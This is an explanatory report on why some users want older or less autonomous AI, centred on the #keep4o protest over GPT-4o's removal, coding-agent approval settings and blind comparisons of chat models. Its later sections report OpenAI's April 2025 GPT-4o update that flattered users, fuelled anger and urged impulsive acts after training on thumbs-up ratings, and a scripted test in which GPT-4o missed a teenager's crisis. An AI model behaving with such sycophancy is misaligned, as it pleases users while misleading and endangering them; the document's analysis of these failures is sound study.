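# Why some users prefer older, less capable or less autonomous AI

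## What people are asking for, and four explanations of why

AI companies replace their systems every few months. A new version can usually do more than the last, and in recent years it has often done more without asking the user first. Most users switch to the new version, but some ask for an older one back or turn off the new system's ability to act on its own.

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, ran mainly on a model called GPT-4o for more than a year. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers until February 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), these users needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

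A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands over many steps. Programmers can make it ask before each change. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners who use such agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 22.4% refuse to give blanket permission and want the agent to ask every time.

Airline pilots can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. In 2019, an anonymous Airbus A320 pilot in the forum thread *FAA SAFO Guidance to Manual flying proficiency* reported doing this three-quarters of the time below 10,000 feet, with automatic engine thrust control also off.

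### Less capable or less autonomous

Capability is how well a system can do a task. Autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person's approval. The ChatGPT user accepts less capability, at least by the usual tests, but isn't asking for a change in autonomy. In an ordinary conversation, both the old and new models only answer.

Programmers often want the most capable model available. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work between August and October 2025. Six of them used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released during those months. Yet nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change the agent made. The researchers also asked 99 other developers how much they enjoyed working with agents compared with working without them, and the average answer was 5.1 on a scale from one to six. They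 recruited these respondents from people already active around AI tools, so the score is weak evidence about developers in general. But it does show that people can be enthusiastic about what an agent can do and still control it closely.

The pilot gives up no capability either. The autopilot works as well as before and is one button away.

A separate explanation is that people want what is familiar. Someone who would be equally loyal to whichever version they learned on has no objection to capability or autonomy itself. Familiarity could account for much of the demand for GPT-4o, but it does not explain well why programmers limit tools that are often only weeks old. The clearest evidence against it would be people who have used neither version choosing the older or more limited one, since they cannot be choosing out of habit.

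### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers have had a scale for them since the 1970s. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, give it in ten steps:

1. The machine offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
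6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always reports what it did.
8. It acts, and reports only if asked.
9. It acts, and reports only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

This scale measures autonomy, not capability. A thermostat can do only one thing, but because it acts entirely alone, it rates as more autonomous than a very strong model that only gives advice, which sits at the fourth step.

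Parasuraman and his co-authors also divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In a cockpit, for example, the flight director analyses and chooses, then shows the pilot which way to steer, but it does not move the controls. The autopilot does that, and the autothrottle handles only engine thrust. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks airlines to let pilots practise with all approved combinations of the three, such as flying with the flight director and autothrottle on and the autopilot off. The FAA's definition of manual flying includes a pilot controlling only the thrust by hand.

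Coding agents have comparable settings. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the US company Anthropic, Manual mode is at the fifth step. According to Anthropic, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Plan mode lets the agent investigate and propose changes, but normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Another setting lets it edit files in the working folder freely, and the user reviews the changes afterwards. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the actions in the user's place. The ten steps assume one person and one machine, so they don't cover this arrangement, but for the user it is closest to the seventh. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, as Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so those who want the agent to ask first must now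 choose a different setting.

### From release to retirement

The pilot and the programmer can each change a setting, but the ChatGPT user depends on the company to keep the model available. A chat model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training and used to turn a user's text into a reply. For most commercial models, the weights stay on company servers. The user's phone only sends text there and receives text back, so the user can save the conversations but not the model. Some developers publish their weights, which lets anyone with a powerful enough computer run the model for as long as they like.

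When a model runs only on a company's servers, the company sets the timetable. It usually makes a new model the default after release, so users who do not choose a model get the new one. The older one may stay on a menu for a while, which is called legacy access. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations move to the newest models automatically and can turn on some older ones for "a limited transition period". The company then announces that it will withdraw the older model (deprecation) and finally stops serving it (retirement).

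Anthropic's public timetable, *Model deprecations*, commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave notice for the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September 2025 and set its retirement for 30 November. This timing is normal, as Anthropic says it has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews.

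Those periods apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Developers there can call a pinned version, a dated copy that updates do not change. The consumer app has a different schedule. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but developers can call it until April 2027. GPT-4o's remaining dated text versions will stop working in January 2027, eleven months after OpenAI removed the model from the app.

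Companies retire models mainly because each one takes up computing capacity. Anthropic gives this reason, and concedes that people who value a specific model have to switch to another. It has also committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so a retired Claude model could return, but Anthropic owns the weights and decides whether that happens. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some GPT-4o users tried to get around a company's control by building their own versions. Without the weights, they have to imitate GPT-4o with another model or call the real one through the API while it is still available there.

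### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the newer system is worse at what the user wants. It may score higher in mathematics and programming without being more useful to someone writing a novel. If this explanation is right, people should prefer the old system's answers in a blind test, where researchers give both models prompts from real users and remove the models' names from the answers. Demand for the old system should also fall when a later model restores the missing quality, and OpenAI says it improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to GPT-4o's users. However, people in a blind test may prefer sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. For coding agents, researchers would instead compare the same tasks done with and without approval at each step, counting errors and the time taken to repair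 them.

People's reports of errors are weaker evidence than they look because of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, chose it less often, even though its forecasts were better. Someone who says "It got things wrong, so I stopped using it" may be honest, but that doesn't show that the alternative is any better. The experiments compared an algorithm with a person, so they apply to people who go back to doing a task themselves much more than to someone choosing between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are both algorithms.

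Alternatively, people may find the old or limited system more legible, meaning that they can more easily see what it is doing and why, and predict what it will do next. Someone who has used one model for a year knows where it goes wrong. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes, but in unfamiliar places, can be harder to work with. If this explanation is right, people should accept more autonomy once they have logs of the agent's actions and a way to undo them.

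Some of the answers that Salerno and colleagues collected point in this direction. Of their respondents, 67.0% check the agent's logs or its reasoning trace, the running record of its steps. Among those asked about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment and 81.3% when the access had clear bounds, while 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files. But these are statements about what people would do, and several of the conditions, such as an isolated environment, limit the damage from a mistake without making the agent easier to understand. A preference for being able to undo an agent's actions is weak evidence for the same reason. Testing logs alone would be more informative, because logs help people understand the agent without changing how much damage a mistake can do.

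Some people may have no objection to the new system itself but still object to having no say. They want control, meaning the power to choose, approve, stop or undo what a system does. If that is the reason, protest should fade once the choice returns, even if few people use it. People who wanted the old model for itself would also stop protesting when they got it back, but they would then use it, so low use points to control. OpenAI reported that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That fits the control explanation, but the company had restored the model only for paying subscribers, and low overall use doesn't rule out a small group with a strong preference for it.

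One explanation is reactance, the motive to win back a freedom that one feels has been taken away, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, a 2015 review by Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, describes it as an unpleasant arousal that grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat. People in this state tend to rate the lost option higher and the imposed one lower. Praise for a model in the week after its removal is therefore doubtful evidence of its quality, which is one more reason to hide model names in comparisons. The review also covers experiments in which people rationalised a restriction that was certain to take effect but resisted one that might not. If the same holds for software, a company that has reversed a removal should expect more resistance the next time.

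Approval rates are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Someone who nearly always says yes may still value being able to say no, or may have stopped reading the requests. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people use their control when a decision is large enough to be worth their attention. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it slightly. For pilots, control also depends on skill, because a pilot who can no longer fly by hand cannot usefully choose to take over. The FAA warned in 2013, in *Manual Flight Operations*, that continuous use of automatic flight systems does not reinforce manual flying skills.

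The remaining explanation is that users are attached to the old system because they have built habits around it, put work into it or grown fond of it. A writer may have spent months learning how to phrase requests to one model, and someone else may have come to feel that it is company. If attachment explains the demand, people should still ask for the old model even if, in a blind test, they can't tell the two models' answers apart or don't prefer either.

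Demand for an older model that comes from habit or existing work should fall within weeks or months, because people who have rebuilt their prompts and routines around a new model have little reason left to want the old one. Demand that comes from affection may not fall as quickly. OpenAI's account of its users mixes the two kinds of reason. Users needed time to move creative work, which a longer notice period would give them. They also liked GPT-4o's warmth, which could mean that the newer model really was colder or that they had grown fond of the one they knew. A good imitation of GPT-4o would help separate these two explanations, because it should satisfy users who wanted the manner but not those who were attached to GPT-4o itself.

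## The protest over the removal of GPT-4o

### Removal and return

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed seven other models from the app. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, as Wu calculated in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). OpenAI gave no notice, as the software developer Willison pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), and anyone who reopened an old conversation with GPT-4o got replies from GPT-5.

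OpenAI wanted to remove ChatGPT's confusing menu of models, which had names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Many people never changed the default. GPT-5 came with a router that reads each request and picks which version of the model will answer it. Users therefore lost, on the same day, the models they knew and much of their control over which model they got. Fortune's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash* (2025) traced the anger to the router.

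The router also broke down on launch day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 8 August that it had been out of service for "a chunk of the day" and that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Some of the earliest complaints about quality were therefore about this fault and are poor evidence of how GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o once the router worked.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts how thousands of users posted petitions and testimonials within hours. The protest became known by its hashtag, #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described people whose working routines had broken, or who suspected that the router was sending their questions to cheaper models. For others, the loss was more personal. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one Reddit user credited GPT-4o with helping them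 through anxiety and depression.

The next day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, and said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. At first, subscribers had to turn on a setting to see the model, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On 12 August it returned to the main menu for all paid plans, VentureBeat reported, but free users did not get it back. "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice," Altman wrote.

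Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, admitted that failing to keep GPT-4o available in the meantime "was a miss". TechBriefly (2025) reported that he was surprised by how attached people were to the model. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake because users had depended on the old models in their work.

### Routing and retirement

Users who selected the restored GPT-4o did not always get their answers from it. On 2 September OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, even if the user had selected a different model. On 27 September Turley confirmed on X that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a conversation about "sensitive and emotional topics". There was a safety case for the change, because OpenAI had said in August that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional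 dependency, but it affected the conversations that many of the protesters valued most.

Paying users could still select GPT-4o from the menu, but this no longer guaranteed that GPT-4o would reply. According to the campaign's case file (#Keep4o Community, 2026), the screen still showed the name GPT-4o while another model answered. Altman had promised in August to make it clearer which model was responding.

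Starting in December 2025, Duchesne and Xu surveyed GPT-4o users for the *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report* (2026). Among those who had left ChatGPT, 97% gave routing as a reason and 80% as the main one. They recruited through the campaign's hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, so people who had left quietly for other reasons had little chance of taking part. The survey still shows that some of the most committed users had left before OpenAI announced the retirement.

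That announcement came on 29 January 2026, and the removal took effect on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April, but only inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular purpose. Two weeks is hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice". When OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 and o3 later in the year, it allowed 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The campaign also quotes Altman as saying on camera in October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o".

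PiunikaWeb (2026) reported hundreds of new posts on X and Reddit in the days after the announcement. On 10 February the campaign demanded that OpenAI restore access, release the model's text weights and sign a public apology for, among other things, rerouting people without telling them. These demands appear in #Keep4o Community's *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發* (2026), a Chinese translation of its press release. By May the campaign had reduced its demands to the return of GPT-4o for paying users, or an extra subscription offering the model unchanged with a daily limit on use.

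### What 0.1% means

OpenAI justified the timing of the removal partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This is good evidence that most people who used ChatGPT in January 2026 were not making an effort to use the old model, but much weaker evidence of how many people wanted it.

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If half of them opened it on a given day, 0.1% would still be 350,000 people. The 0.1% figure appears to include everyone on the free plan, and OpenAI did not give the share among paying users. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option.

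Few people change a default, even for something better. Before GPT-5, 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day, according to figures from Altman quoted in Willison (2025). In the first days after GPT-5 arrived with its router, those shares rose to 24% and 7%. Most subscribers had not opened the menu to choose a stronger model, and some of those who preferred GPT-4o in January probably left the default in place too.

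Routing also makes the 0.1% figure harder to interpret. By January, OpenAI had been sending some GPT-4o conversations to other models for four months, and some users had left because of it. The figure reflects demand for a version of GPT-4o that could switch to another model without warning and cost at least $20 a month. Demand for the model as it was in July 2025 could have been higher, though nothing suggests it would have come close to a majority.

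### What the first protesters wrote

Lai's study covers the first nine days, from 6 to 14 August 2025. Lai collected every retrievable public English post on X with the hashtag #keep4o, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two people read each post and marked it against ten categories. About 13% of the posts showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on GPT-4o as a tool, mainly for work. About 27% showed emotional attachment. Each figure includes the 6.3% of posts that showed both.

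One user described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and its loss as a huge blow. Another had named the model and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Fifty-nine percent of the posts fitted none of the ten categories, so the sample includes many protests with no stated personal stake.

The figure for dependence at work is probably too high. Lai's readers marked only 55 posts, or 3.7%, as being about productivity or automating tasks. The study's definitions also place another 143 posts, about feeling confident, validated or understood, under instrumental dependency, though most people would call those feelings an emotional benefit. If those posts were counted as attachment instead, attachment would outweigh practical dependence by even more.

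Lai then used a computer to search the posts for listed words and phrases, to test whether people who wrote about losing a choice were more likely to protest in the language of rights. "No option" or "can't choose" counted as an explicit loss of choice, and "forced" or "dictated" as coercion. Words such as "rights", "democracy" and "consent" counted as a rights-based protest, and "grief", "friend" and "betrayal" as a protest about a relationship.

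| Language about lost choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Protest about a relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only indirect | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit loss of choice | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercion | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Rights-based protest was more than three times as common in the posts about coercion, while protest about a relationship hardly varied. Lai reads this as consistent with reactance. But the 51.6% rate in the coercion posts is only 16 of 31 posts, so the underlying rate could easily be anywhere between a third and two-thirds. The posts are also not independent, because ten accounts wrote 28.1% of the whole sample and one of them wrote 79 posts. Explicit complaints about lost choice made no difference, so the whole effect comes from the posts with the strongest language.

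The word lists also overlap. "Removed without consent" counts as coercion and "consent" counts as rights-based protest, so a post using that phrase would count as both. Even where the words differ, a complaint that OpenAI forced a change on someone is already partly a complaint about rights.

The human readers also judged whether each post mentioned a loss of choice. Their judgments are more useful than the word lists, which caught only 10% to 12% of the posts the readers had marked. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the readers found some loss of choice in about 665 posts, or 45% of the sample, including complaints that the change had come without warning. About 340 posts, or 23%, said more directly that users had lost a choice or had the change forced on them. So the complaint was at least as common as attachment. But the table's top row, which is meant for posts that said nothing explicit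 about choice, includes nearly 300 of those 340 posts, so the comparison between the rows is unreliable.

### The protest over eight months

Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, and in all languages. The sample has 61,846 original posts (no replies or reposts) from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting surged in August, rose again around later changes to the model, and was highest around the retirement in February.

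About 40% of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to what OpenAI had done. Each post could count under at most two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style of interaction and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
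| Wider public or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11.4% |

Attachment was the most common reason, but quality and rights were nearly as common, and no reason appeared in a majority of posts. About 48% of the classified posts also made a specific demand. In 46% of those, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or accept some responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access restored or kept.

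Only 2.3% of the classified posts were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model or reaching GPT-4o through the API. Wu concludes that users doubted whether a replacement was possible. There is some support for this, since 28% of the posts that gave a reason said nothing equivalent existed. But someone who has moved happily to another chatbot has little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so the share of posts about alternatives would be low even if thousands of people had found one.

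Both studies leave out people who didn't mind the change and people who minded but said nothing, which affects every number they report. The accounts in Wu's sample posted almost ten times each on average, and the shares are percentages of posts, so the most active campaigners count the most. The numbers in both studies can show which arguments the campaign used, but not how common each view was among people who had used GPT-4o.

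Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts, and has not finished checking the results. One researcher reclassified the reasons in 200 posts, and Wu compared the results with the majority classification from five AI models. Agreement on the six main reasons ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for a rough ranking, but a gap of one or two percentage points between reasons is not meaningful. Wu has not yet reported similar checks for the topics or the demands.

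### The study and the campaign share a dataset

The campaign's case file and Wu's paper both report an analysis of 61,846 posts from X, covering the same months and divided into themes, reasons and claims, with eight themes in each. Two teams working independently are very unlikely to have ended up with exactly the same number of posts. The case file came out in May 2026, three months before Wu's paper, so either the campaign had Wu's analysis before it was published or both drew on a shared collection. Wu signs the paper as an independent researcher, and its reference list does not include the case file.

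A sympathetic researcher can still count accurately, but the two documents cannot independently confirm each other. Comparing them is useful because their results differ. The campaign put 4,951 posts under a trusted relationship with GPT-4o, or 36% of the posts that gave a reason, and Wu put 8,403, or 37%, under the corresponding reason. The share put under the failure of substitutes was 18% in the campaign's version and 28% in Wu's. Attachment is the most common reason under both sets of rules, but the apparent importance of missing alternatives depends heavily on how the analyst defines the category.

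The campaign stresses that 44% of the posts with a clear theme were about OpenAI's power and decisions, and it objects to descriptions of its members as unhealthily attached. But in its own count, the most common reason for wanting the model was a trusted relationship. Both can be true, since someone may want GPT-4o back out of affection and spend most of their posts attacking OpenAI.

### Japanese and English comments

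The balance between affection and complaints also differed by language. For *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 comments from 8 and 9 August, almost all from X, by searching for terms such as "4o" instead of the campaign's hashtag. Emotional attachment appeared in 58 of the 74 Japanese comments (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). The English comments contained more insults, more criticism of the company and many more jokes and memes that fitted no category.

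A gap of 40 points is too large to be chance, even in a sample this small. Naito attributes it to culture, citing psychological research that contrasts a more interdependent sense of self in East Asia with a more independent one in the West. The data cannot test this explanation, because Japanese and English speakers may also use X differently, and the people who chose to comment in the first two days may have differed in other ways.

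Naito and GPT-5 each classified the comments, and Naito settled the disagreements. Each comment went into only one category, and unclear ones went into the category with the stronger emotional tone. These rules make attachment look more common and everything else look rarer. Only six of the 150 comments count as comparisons of performance, and there is no category for loss of choice. In one of the Japanese comments that Naito presents as an example of attachment, the commenter calls the old model a friend and then asks OpenAI to let users choose it again. In a study that allowed two labels, this comment would have counted as both attachment and loss of choice.

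### Loss of choice or loss of quality

Lai concludes that the coercive removal of choice was a key catalyst in turning individual grievances into a collective protest about rights. The study cannot show this, because everyone in it was already using the campaign's hashtag, so it has no data on people who complained but did not protest. Lai also did not measure complaints about GPT-5's quality in the same way as loss of choice, and so could not tell which had more influence. Lai acknowledges that the figures are associations.

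A rough comparison of Wu's figures shows that users cited quality of interaction and users' rights almost equally often. But a third of the posts that appealed to rights gave no other reason, compared with 11% of those that praised GPT-4o's style or answers. For some people, then, the way OpenAI had acted was reason enough to object. Among posts that asked for access to GPT-4o, however, trust in the model and rights were equally common reasons, at about 25% each, followed by quality of interaction and the lack of an alternative, at about 17% each.

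OpenAI removed eight models on 7 August, including o3 and GPT-4.1, all in the same way and without warning, but the campaign that lasted for months was about GPT-4o. This is the strongest evidence against loss of choice as the main cause of the protest. Some users did complain about losing other models, and Platformer mentions people who missed o3's personality. Part of the reason for the difference is that GPT-4o had been the default and had far more users. Still, if losing a choice were enough to cause the protest, a campaign to bring back all the old models would have made more sense than a campaign for one.

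Some people also mourn a model even when its removal was announced in advance. On 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people held a funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, a family of models from Anthropic. The company had announced in May that it would retire three of them, and it shut them off two months later. The event ended with a mock resurrection, so it was partly a joke, but the mourners also talked about missing the model's voice.

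The February 2026 protest is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave notice this time and had already released two models that it said had better personalities, yet the protest was larger than the one in August. Reactance would predict a larger protest, since OpenAI had backed down once before. But users would also have kept complaining about quality if the new models still fell short, as many posts claimed. The campaign had also had six months to organise, and the loss now looked permanent.

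Campaigners often combined the two complaints. The site Keep4o argued that GPT-5 did not replace GPT-4o's "nuanced interaction and creative writing", and that removing the older model therefore violated paying users' right to choose. A right to choose between models matters only to users who prefer one of them. Loss of choice therefore probably explains the protesters' demands better than it explains why they cared. It gave novelists, lonely people and annoyed subscribers a shared complaint against OpenAI, and the company could restore the model menu within a day. But most of the reasons they gave for wanting GPT-4o were about what it was like to talk to and what they had built up with it.

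## Was GPT-4o better than the models that replaced it?

The protesters said that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and less useful to them. GPT-5 was the stronger model on the usual tests. It scored 74.9% on real-world programming problems, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o*. But few of the protesters had complained about programming, and a coding score doesn't measure how well a model responds to someone whose partner has just left.

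### Blind comparisons

Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings and training data to AI developers, paid 490 people to compare the two models without knowing which was which. They spent 750 hours on 850 conversations. Each evaluator wrote a prompt on a personal subject, such as sensitive life advice, venting or casual conversation, and got two replies labelled A and B in random order. For GPT-4o, Surge used chatgpt-4o-latest, the API copy of the version in ChatGPT, so the evaluators talked to more or less the model that users had lost.

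The question was "Overall, which response was better?", with answers ranging from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In conversations of this kind, GPT-4o won 48% of the comparisons and GPT-5 won 43%, with 9% tied.

Surge AI calls this a clear preference, which is too strong. If people liked the two models equally, a gap this wide would still occur by chance about one time in eight. It is safer to conclude that opinion was close to evenly split. Even that is some evidence against the view that the protesters only missed seeing the model's name in a menu, because these evaluators couldn't see the name.

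The evaluators' comments support some of the complaints about coldness. They marked more than half of each model's replies as robotic, but GPT-5's more often. When people wanted to vent, GPT-5 sometimes gave them solutions in bullet points. One evaluator wrote that GPT-5's advice was useful and clear but missed the vulnerability in the message, which GPT-4o had picked up. However, GPT-4o tended to end a reply without asking anything, which some evaluators found "dismissive". GPT-5 usually offered a next step, though in much the same words each time.

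An anonymous developer also built a public test, which opened about a week after GPT-5's launch. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds and in each one voted between two unlabelled answers to the same prompt. The site then told them which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reported a slight majority for GPT-5, with "a substantial portion" still choosing GPT-4o, but gave no counts. Its report was based on results that visitors chose to post on social media, and people may be more likely to post a result that surprised them.

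The two tests also handled style differently. The website's developer told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise visitors could easily tell them apart. That hid the models' identities well, but it also removed some of what people liked or disliked about them. Surge AI didn't restrict style, so an evaluator who had followed the controversy could probably have guessed which reply came from GPT-4o.

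Fiction writers had a more specific complaint about usefulness. One Reddit user quoted by VentureBeat used ChatGPT to build imaginary worlds, untangle plots and get past writer's block. They accepted that GPT-5 was much better for research and coding, but found GPT-4o much better for stories. The website's prompts included creative writing, and VentureBeat says people who used ChatGPT for creative work often still favoured GPT-4o there. This evidence again depends on what visitors posted. It makes the complaint believable but doesn't measure how much worse GPT-5 was, or for how many writers.

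Both tests used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so they are weak evidence of whether the February 2026 protesters were right about the later models they were left with.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

When people vote for the reply they like better, they can also favor a model with serious flaws. OpenAI discovered this in April 2025, when it released a version of GPT-4o that users had liked in testing and had to withdraw it within days.

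OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update's release and withdrawal. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

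The cause was the way OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a set of prompts, and the training system scores each reply and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

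Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and one reply points out the flaw while another calls the plan brilliant. The second will often get more thumbs-up, because people rate a reply soon after reading it, long before the business fails. If this happens across many conversations, training on those ratings makes praise more likely whether or not the plan deserves it. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it or the model having any aim of its own.

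OpenAI wrote that feedback from users "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* summarises an earlier statement, in which the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so user feedback may be only part of the cause.

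OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

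This was an alignment failure in both usual senses, since the model acted against its developer's intentions and its users' interests. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, so the name covers several slightly different models. The version that protesters campaigned for in August was milder than the April one, which had been gone for more than three months, but it was still more sycophantic than GPT-5. Surge AI's evaluators marked 9% of its replies for sycophancy, compared with 2% of GPT-5's.

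Evaluators marked flattery in 9% of replies, too few to explain most of the comparisons that GPT-4o won. But evaluators can mark only the flattery they notice, and flattery works best on people who don't notice it. Like OpenAI's A/B test, Surge AI's question measured how people feel about a reply just after reading it.

A reply can please someone and still serve them badly. One of Surge AI's evaluators wrote as someone frustrated by a lack of success in dating. GPT-4o mostly offered reassurance ("you're worthy of love, just as you are"), while GPT-5 suggested working on self-awareness and asking trusted friends for feedback. The evaluator preferred GPT-5, so people do sometimes see through flattery. But warmth is often what someone needs. A person who wants to complain about a bad day gets little from a list of solutions, however sound. Pleasing replies serve people badly mainly when those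 people want to hear something untrue or are in more danger than they realise.

### A clinical test of empathy and safety

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) looked for this difference by testing GPT-4o, o4-mini (a reasoning model from the following generation) and GPT-5-mini (a small model in the GPT-5 family). A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, with ten messages in each. Eight conversations were about mental health, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. In the other six, the user treated the AI as a companion, for example by trying to start a romance with it. Each model went through every conversation five times, for a total of 2,100 replies.

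Another AI model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, using written clinical criteria and the conversation so far. Empathy meant recognising, validating and reflecting what the user felt. Crisis detection meant noticing signs of danger and responding to them. Advice safety meant avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional questions to professionals. The overall score was a weighted average in which crisis detection counted for 30% and empathy for 15%.

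| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Do the models clearly differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | Probably |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | No |
| Boundaries between AI and user | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | No |
| Overall | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | No |

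The overall averages don't show how low GPT-4o scored at some points in a conversation. In one scripted conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's average for crisis detection fell to 3.6 at the second and third messages, and it missed the crisis in two of its five runs. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In another, where a lonely retired person gradually comes to depend on the AI, GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 at the first message to 4 at the eighth, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at almost 10. Five runs per script is a very small sample, but the same difference between the models appeared in both the mental health and the companion conversations.

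Empathy scores stayed level throughout, so GPT-4o could respond kindly to someone's distress and still miss the danger they were in. This is about as clear an example as a scripted test can give of a model pleasing users without serving their interests.

GPT-4o was the more careful model when giving advice. When a user asked about stopping medication, it consistently suggested talking to a doctor. The newer models were more willing to engage, and in the conversation about panic attacks GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for advice safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. This willingness counts as a fault in the scoring, though a user who wanted practical help might not see it as one. GPT-4o was also better at resisting a user who tried to guilt it into giving unsafe medical advice. These results don't support a simple division between a dangerous GPT-4o and safe successors, and the three models' overall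 scores were too close to separate.

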